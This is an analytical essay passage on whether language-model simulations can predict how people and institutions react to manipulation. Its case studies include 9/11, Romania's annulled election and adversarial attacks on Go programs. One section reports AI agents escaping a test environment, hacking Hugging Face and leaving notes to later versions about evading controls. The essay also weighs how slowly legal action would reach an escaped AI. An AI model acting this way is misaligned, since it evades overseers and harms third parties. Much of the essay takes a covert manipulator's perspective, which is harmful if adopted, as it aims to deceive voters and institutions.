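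American flight crews used to learn a "Common Strategy" for hijackings, which drew on scores of cases since the 1960s. They were to give hijackers what they wanted, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the army. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the longer past hijackings had lasted, the more likely they were to end peacefully. The strategy assumed that hijackers wanted something negotiable, such as asylum, and did not want to die.

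On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four planes to use as missiles. The first three hit the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. On the fourth, United 93, the passengers fought back. *WE HAVE SOME PLANES*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, gives the times of most of these events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:42 | United 93 takes off from Newark, more than 25 minutes late |
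| 8:46 | The first plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | The second plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:28 | Hijackers attack the crew of United 93 |
| 9:32 | A hijacker announces that there is a bomb on board and tells everyone to sit |
| Soon afterwards | Passengers and crew start phoning people on the ground, and learn about the World Trade Center |
| 9:57 | Passengers attack the hijackers |
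| 10:03 | The plane crashes in a field in Pennsylvania |

At least ten passengers and two crew members shared information with people on the ground. One caller said the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers acted 29 minutes after the hijacking began, and the plane crashed about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The hijackers had been aiming for the Capitol or the White House, according to the 9/11 Commission.

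Anyone relying on decades of hijacking records would have predicted that passengers would stay in their seats. That forecast was roughly right for three planes and wrong for the fourth. A simulation of passengers who wanted to live might have predicted what happened on the fourth, but only if the planner had thought to include phone calls and the news from New York. The hijackers apparently hadn't taken these into account. Callers reported that the hijackers knew about the calls and didn't seem to care, and the Commission suggests that the hijacker flying the plane may not have realised what the passengers would learn.

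The news may not have been the only cause. At 8:59, before the second crash, a passenger on United 175 told his mother that people on board were thinking of storming the cockpit. A minute later, another told his father that he thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building. Their plane hit the South Tower at 9:03, at most 21 minutes after the hijackers had attacked. These passengers had also begun to abandon the old habit, but they ran out of time. Speed helped the plan succeed on that plane, and United 93's late departure removed some of that advantage.

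### Officials who changed too slowly

Officials on the ground were slower than the passengers, although they had more information. At 9:07, air traffic controllers in Boston asked the national command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to tell pilots in the air to secure their cockpits. The Commission found no evidence that the centre did so, or that American Airlines sent its pilots any warning of this kind. At 9:19 a United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, started warning his flights on his own initiative. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. At 9:26 the pilot asked him to confirm it, and the attack began two minutes later. No one at the FAA or the airlines had dealt with several hijackings at once before.

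They had been slow for years before that. The Commission writes that decisive security measures had come only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot. In 1993 the authorities rejected a ban on small knives, partly because the extra false alarms would have congested checkpoints. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list had about 60,000 known and suspected terrorists. FAA officials were confident that they had domestic hijacking under control because no terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986.

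A planner who expected institutions to respond slowly would therefore often have been right, but the same record was a poor guide to what the government would do once it took the threat seriously. After attacks on American forces in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, presidents withdrew the troops, and jihadists routinely cited the Lebanon withdrawal as proof of weakness. After a bombing in Berlin in 1986 and a plot to kill a former president in 1993, presidents ordered limited air or missile strikes. A planner who studied these cases would have had little reason to expect the United States to be at war in Afghanistan within a month of 11 September.

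An opponent can also seem to have changed when it hasn't. American officials regarded the 1986 air strikes on Libya as a success and concluded that air power could stop terrorism. Later evidence, including the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, showed that the strikes had not ended Muammar Qadhafi's interest in terrorism. A simulation calibrated in 1987 might have wrongly treated Libya as deterred.

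### An annulled election in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little presence in the mainstream media, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 23% of the vote. One poll completed two days earlier had put him at 8%. His TikTok videos received millions of views in the last days of the campaign.

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) describes what the Constitutional Court did next. On 2 December, after a partial recount, it validated the result. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports describing manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state. On the evening of 5 December the court announced that it would not consider new complaints until after the second round, due on 8 December. On 6 December it annulled the whole election, although some people had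 already started voting in the second round.

No court in Europe had done this before, according to Verfassungsblog. A forecaster with a complete record of the judges' conduct up to the evening of 5 December would probably have predicted that the second round would go ahead. The one hint came in October, when the court excluded another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, because of her statements and behaviour, which critics said it had no power to do. Verfassungsblog argues that the court's broad reading of its powers in that case made the annulment possible. A simulated judge who had read about the October case might have raised annulment as a possibility, but it's hard to see how a planner could have estimated its probability.

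Tens of thousands of people protested against the annulment, and the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won the first round in May 2025 but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, by 46.4% to 53.6%. *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since opened a criminal file after receiving 600 complaints about the annulment. Anyone who wanted Georgescu as president failed, but the outcome may have pleased those who mainly wanted Romanians to distrust their elections.

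The facts remain in dispute. A December 2024 New York Times report, quoted by a reader under the Verfassungsblog article, found no evidence of a Russian role in the published documents. It also mentioned a Romanian news outlet's investigation, according to which a centrist party had initially paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In November 2026 President Dan said that the annulment was not based directly on Russian interference, but that Russia may still have tried to interfere (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026). His office instead cites undisclosed promotion on social media, unmarked advertising and breaches of campaign finance rules, according to Elbers's *2024* (2026).

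Lawyers also disagree about whether the court acted properly. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not judge the Romanian case. It stated that, as a rule, "the voters must trust that their vote is final" (JURIST, *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections*, 2025). It also recommended that courts not annul an election solely on classified information, and that the law clearly state their power to annul elections (Radio Romania International, *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections*, 2025). In an interview, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Romanian court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici and Hera, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, 2026).

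Two years after the annulment there was still no official report, according to *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (Digi24, 2026). A political scientist interviewed in *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului* (Ungureanu and Duca, 2026) says it remains unclear what state institutions knew about Georgescu's campaign before the vote. If they learned of it only after the vote, they reacted in less than two weeks. If they had known for months, the case is closer to that of the FAA, which responded suddenly and only after the damage was visible.

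### When AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test, so it was far from a planned bid for power, but it is a rare chance to see how institutions respond when AI agents attack somebody.

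Much of the response was legal. On 4 August, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all records of the incident, including any notes in which an agent explained to later versions of itself how to escape the company's controls. On 29 September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew beforehand that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November, California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

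This response was much more predictable than the Romanian one. Large data breaches in the United States usually lead to investigations, orders to keep records and lawsuits. Even the most novel legal rule was already in force. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to argue that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A simulation that included the state's laws could have anticipated a lot of this. New requirements for OpenAI are harder to predict because they depend partly on the courts. The nonprofit suing OpenAI wants an order to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

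The lawsuits target the company rather than the agents, but they could still be serious for an AI system with plans of its own, because its developer can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. However, the first lawsuit came about two months after the incident, which would have given a system that had already escaped its developer's control time to act.

### A Go program that lost to a weak player

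Researchers can't rerun a historical case with a different opponent, but they can rerun a game of Go. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

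Human amateurs can beat the second program. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The method also worked against other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo trained by playing millions of games against copies of itself, and each improvement in one copy forced the other to improve. It still had a weakness that an opponent with a different aim could find. A plan tested in a simulation against a clever, adapting rival may likewise still have weaknesses that the rival doesn't expose.

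However, the attacker had rehearsed too, using a frozen copy of KataGo during training to predict how KataGo would answer each move. This worked because the copy was exact and the real KataGo did not change between games. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument, since practising against a perfect copy of an opponent can work extremely well as long as the opponent stays the same.

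*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training attacker and defender in turns against each other, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

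An old plan may therefore fail against a defender who has learned from it, while a new plan succeeds. But the new attackers in Go could train against the improved defender as often as they liked. Somebody who attacks a government can't practise thousands of times against the government as it is after the first attack. Go also has fixed rules, so KataGo had no equivalent of the Romanian court's power to annul the election.

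### Which cases people remember

These cases are a poor sample of what usually happens. If nobody notices a manipulation, there is no response to study. Historians and journalists also write more about surprising responses than routine ones.

Written accounts can give a misleading picture of how opponents respond. Suppose planners carry out 200 manipulations and opponents notice 50. They respond to ten in unexpected ways and to the other 40 in routine ways. If writers cover 90% of the unexpected responses and 10% of the routine ones, a reader will find nine unexpected cases and four routine ones.

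| | Surprising responses | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| All noticed manipulations | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| All manipulations | 10 of 200 | 5% |

Anyone relying on the published cases would greatly overestimate how often planners are surprised. United 93 and the Romanian court are typical of those cases.

The selection can also make opponents seem less adaptable than they are. A government that quietly improves its defences leaves no public record, and neither does a planner who gives up because the target looks too well guarded.

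The low figure of 5% also wouldn't reassure a planner whose attack everyone is bound to notice. A group that seizes a government can't keep the seizure secret, as a campaign that pays a baker may be able to do forever. Such a group needs to know how often opponents respond in surprising ways to large attacks they notice, and I don't think anyone knows that.

Enders and Sandler's study suffers less from this problem because it uses every quarter in the period, including the quiet ones. Someone could study elections similarly by listing every national election in a region over ten years, looking for covert campaigns in each, and recording what the authorities did, even if they did nothing. Undetected campaigns would still be missing, but dramatic responses would no longer be overrepresented.

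## Whether simulated populations change as real ones do

Researchers have now compared simulated people with several hundred thousand real ones.

A simulation can do well in these comparisons by reproducing published results, predicting the results of unpublished experiments, or predicting how people behave after a policy or something else in their lives has changed. The model may reproduce published results from memory alone. Predicting unpublished results requires more than memory, but the participants usually still live under the conditions described in the model's training text. Only predictions of behavior after a change test the Lucas critique, and there are very few of them.

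### Repeating published experiments

Most of the older comparisons repeat known experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, one team simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes. An interaction means that the difference depends on something else, such as a person's age. The reflexivity objection is that the effect of a message depends on whether people know who is behind it, which is an interaction.

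Even the 76% may partly reflect memory. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people mind losses less than real people do. A planner who tested taking something away from a simulated population might therefore underestimate how hard real people would fight to keep it.

### Predicting unpublished experiments

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers with and without each treatment, such as a persuasive message, and took the difference as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies not yet published when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments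 Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported an overall correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. That hardly matters to a campaign choosing the best of forty drafts, but it matters to one weighing the benefit of a deception against the risk of exposure. Suppose a simulation predicts an effect of 12 points when the real effect is 6. If exposure then halves the real effect, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the campaign gets only 3 points.

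Newer models can forecast more than survey results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans economists had registered for their trials, and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error on these 21 papers was 0.021, while the older GPT-5.1's was 0.030.

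Vivalt asked the models for each effect directly instead of having them play the participants. All but two of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with were also randomised trials, which compare people who are given something with others who live under the same laws and read the same news. The other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These are much closer to a change of policy, but an average over all the papers is little guide to those two.

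In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) predicted survey answers before residents gave them, so the model could not have memorised them. They built a simulated copy of each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's profile and 258 earlier answers. GPT-4.1 then predicted how the copies would answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, and 1,161 residents later took the survey.

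When questions were ranked by average answer, the simulation's ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one. The rankings from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.98, so most of the simulation's shortfall was the model's error. The simulation did better on differences between city and county residents, where its correlation with the real data was 0.88, at least as high as the correlation between the two halves. It also made some large mistakes about everyday life. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when 37.5% had.

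Bafna and colleagues asked new questions a year later, but they weren't studying a change that should have made people behave differently. Their result suggests that a simulation can fill gaps in a survey of a fairly stable population.

### A good fit can hide a wrong response

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether simulated people who answer like real ones also respond to an intervention as real ones do. They used an experiment that tried 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models simulated the participants' beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental actions.

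The models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points out of 100, only slightly more than those of simple regressions (about 23). But their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in people's answers and the error in the effects was only 0.10, so predicting people's answers well in one country gave little reason to trust the predicted effect there.

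Li and Ji then tested several prompts against data from 5,093 participants who had received no intervention and looked for the best fit, as a careful planner would. Showing the models how similar people had answered gave the best fit for all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44.

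Another prompt used a psychological theory to make the models reason from values and beliefs to actions. It reduced the error in the simulated effects in eight of nine cases, which favours the view that simulating motives works better than copying habits. But a planner who judged the prompts only against people's existing behaviour would not reliably have chosen this one. The prompt also made the simulated people too consistent. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants, 0.39 with the original prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt.

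The models in this experiment (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were weak by late 2026 standards, so current ones may make smaller errors. The warning is still relevant to tools such as *PolicySim*, whose agents learn from past posts on X and Weibo.

Training on people's responses to many treatments is a more promising approach. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. For studies not in its training data, its predictions were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the same model without this training. This resembles giving an economist data from many policies instead of one, though a single experiment rarely changes people's expectations about the world outside it.

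### What a changed prompt implies

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified a problem that a better model wouldn't solve. They showed simulated shoppers 40 grocery products and varied each price from zero to twice the usual amount. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products, and a longer shelf life. In a real experiment, the price is set at random, so it can't affect what a shopper paid in the past.

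An invented formula shows how this distorts the result. Suppose that the share of shoppers who buy a product is

50% − 10 points × (its price − the competing product's price)

with prices in dollars. If both cost $4, half the shoppers buy it. Raising its price to $5 should reduce the share to 40%. But if the model silently assumes that the competitor now charges $4.80, the share falls only to 48%, and the simulation misses most of the effect.

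The actual distortion was worse. As prices rose, about 1,000 real Americans bought less, while the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

Gui and Toubia blame the prompt, which is ambiguous. "The product costs $5" can be read as a question about what customers would do if somebody set the price at $5, or about what they do in shops where it happens to be $5. In the notation of causal inference, the two readings correspond to P(*Y* | do(*D*)) and P(*Y* | *D*), where *D* is the price and *Y* the purchase. Even a perfect model can't answer both questions correctly when the prompt is the same. Training text mostly describes prices that people observed, not ones that an experimenter set.

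Adding detail helped only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a drink that competed with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coke if it cost no more than the other drink and never if it cost more, whereas real shoppers are less attentive. Telling the model that an experimenter had drawn the price at random worked better, reducing the error by between 1% and over 60%, depending on the model. However, this prompt also asked the model to predict customers' behavior as an expert instead of playing a customer, so part of the improvement may come from the change of role.

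A planner who simulates manipulation has the same problem and another one. If a prompt mentions that the local baker praises the candidate, the model may simulate a town that already liked the candidate. Saying that the campaign picked its bakers at random would remove that error. But part of a campaign's effect comes from what real voters conclude from its actions. If they learn that it paid the bakers, they may decide that it is desperate or that it has bought other people too. The simulated voters should draw these conclusions too, but their past should stay the same. To write such a prompt, the planner has to know which beliefs the strategy would change.

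### Responses to real policies

The Covid-19 simulation by Koaik and colleagues comes closer to testing a response to policy. It outperformed a standard statistical model by 21% overall, but the results differed greatly between the kinds of place where people spent their time.

| Typical error, in percentage points | Statistical model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and leisure | 23.2 | 14.4 |
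| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |

The simulation is more accurate than the statistical model overall only because of its results for workplaces. Without them, its average error is 29.4 points, compared with 24.9 for the statistical model. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models do well where people decide how to respond to a rule and badly where routine matters more.

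The test also covered only ten dates and began after residents had lived with changing restrictions for a year and a half. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, came out after the pandemic, and each prompt included the date, so its responses may have drawn partly on training data about what happened.

Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, used survey answers from 1,068 Dutch tenants in a simulation. Adding a profile of what each tenant hoped for and worried about in an energy renovation, such as a warmer home or a higher rent, made the simulation more accurate. But it predicted answers to questions such as how much a tenant cares about comfort, not what tenants did when a landlord started to renovate.

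In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, predicted which kinds of organisation would gain or lose from AI policies dated 2024 or later. The industry had changed a great deal in the meantime, with ChatGPT's release among the changes. GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 out of 1, while always giving the most common answer scored 0.39. However, another language model had extracted the "correct" answers from experts' analyses, so the score measures agreement with experts about who benefits, not with what the organisations went on to do.

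Predicting whether a bill would pass was harder. Given the text of 99 bills, a language model scored 0.80, lower than the 0.86 possible from knowing only whether a bill was before the United States Congress. Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89.

### How simulated people respond to influence

Simulated people can be easier to influence than real ones. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do, and became more trusting when told to. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please the user, which developers encourage when they train models to be helpful.

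In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. If you expect your opponent to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, but an opponent who expects that will ask for 18. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. At least in this test with models from 2024 or earlier, the simulated players were poor substitutes for people who try to anticipate their opponents' choices.

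An experiment in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* compares the effect of arguing for an action with the effect of merely mentioning it. The agents, which played organisations, took the action 5.8% of the time when nobody suggested it, 35.5% of the time after another agent made a full argument for it, and 40.5% of the time when the prompt only listed it as an option. A simulated judge might therefore annul an election only because the designer mentioned annulment, which makes it hard to learn from a simulation how likely such a move is.

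Governments also make many decisions in groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. In one, participants judged the same proposal after being told that either an adversary or somebody else had written it. Some participants decided alone, some discussed the question as equals in a chatroom, and some advised a leader who made the decision. The simulation matched the human results for individuals in all three experiments, and it matched the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups.

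This is encouraging for a planner, because the experiment about the proposal tests whether people react to who is behind it. But the human results had been public since 2022, and the participants were taking a survey rather than managing a crisis. Officials in a wargame can also invent moves that the organisers didn't expect.

Apparently nobody has yet told simulated people that someone is manipulating them and compared their reaction with that of real people, although there are human results to compare with. Besides Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that a role-playing exercise about how language models learn reduced by 42% the odds that an AI would persuade someone. If the AI persuaded half of the people who hadn't done the exercise, it would persuade about 37% of those who had.

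### What supporters and critics recommend

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers should cautiously use simulations now for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They think better prompts, training on social science data and repeated testing can solve the remaining problems, including poor accuracy in unfamiliar settings.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, object that researchers mostly judge simulated people by whether they sound right. An agent can talk like a voter and still make decisions that no voter would. Training on more human data may not fix this, because trained agents can fail in conditions unlike those in the data, which are the conditions people want to simulate. Li and Tao also stress that conversation is only part of a society. For example, a simulation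 without a ranking system can't represent a platform's policy of showing misinformation to fewer people.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon the problems will be solved. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, likewise treat exploratory research separately when they set out the assumptions needed to use simulated participants. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) draws on work in emergency preparedness to argue that a simulation's usefulness depends on how an institution builds it into its planning.

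Exploring strategies in a simulation is safe because a study of real people can follow. A planner who must avoid alerting anyone has to skip that study and treat the simulation as the final evidence, which none of these researchers recommends.

### A direct test

A better experiment would combine Bafna and colleagues' early registration with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure. Researchers could recruit 1,800 volunteers for a study of persuasion, interview them and build a simulated copy of each. A third would talk to a chatbot that tries to change their minds about a local issue. Another third would do the same after reading the chatbot's instructions, and the rest would talk to it about something else.

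The researchers could calibrate the simulation on a separate group that never sees the instructions, since a planner could collect such data too. They would then fix the model and the prompts, and register the predicted effect of disclosure before any volunteer started. If *E*₀ is the chatbot's effect when its purpose stays hidden and *E*₁ its effect after disclosure, the quantity to predict is

*R* = *E*₁ − *E*₀

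The table gives invented results for two simulations.

| Change in opinion, in points | Purpose hidden (*E*₀) | Purpose disclosed (*E*₁) | Reaction (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Simulation A | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Simulation B | 20 | 14 | −6 |

Simulation A predicts the behaviour of unsuspecting people perfectly but misses nearly all of the reaction. Simulation B overstates both effects by 8 points but gets the reaction right, and a planner could correct for a constant error. However, a planner who checked the simulations only against existing behaviour would choose A.

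If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of *R* with 600 people in each group would be 25 × √(2/600), or about 1.4 points, which is small enough to tell a reaction of −6 from one of −1. A good simulation should also predict better than the rule that disclosure halves the effect, which anyone could take from the earlier experiment.

Researchers need the comparison group, which talks about something else, because they could otherwise mistake random changes of opinion for a reaction. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), when real people answered the same question again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers switched sides. With one language model, several common kinds of simulated person switched 15–18% of the time, although nothing had happened to them. With another model,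 one kind switched only 0.4% of the time.

Volunteers should be free to leave the conversation, so that the researchers can count how many do. The volunteers should later hear an honest message from someone else, to test whether their suspicion now extends to other people.

A longer version would test the Lucas critique. For a month, half the volunteers would use a service where one in ten chatbots has a hidden purpose, and the other half would use a service where six in ten do. Researchers would afterwards tell both groups which chatbots these were. Then everyone would get the same new message, with no disclosure. If Lucas is right, the groups will respond differently because they have learned to expect different conduct. Researchers would calibrate the simulation on the first group only and use it to predict how the second responds. They could also borrow from *A Framework for Using and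 Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which checks whether simulated answers keep up as people change by comparing them with yearly surveys from before and after a model's training data end.

Researchers could already run an inexpensive trial by having GPT-6 Astra simulate Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The model's training data end in April 2026, according to Vivalt, and the experiment ran in July 2026, so the data can't include its result. But the researchers would know the result and might adjust the prompts until the simulation reproduced it.

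Even the full experiment would have limits. People who have agreed to a study of persuasion may be more suspicious than usual at the start and more forgiving at the end. The training text also includes decades of research on warnings, so a model could predict this reaction from precedent and still fail with a new kind of deception. And no government would take part. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success, because a simulation that can't predict how volunteers react to a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to predict how a state reacts to an attempt to seize power.
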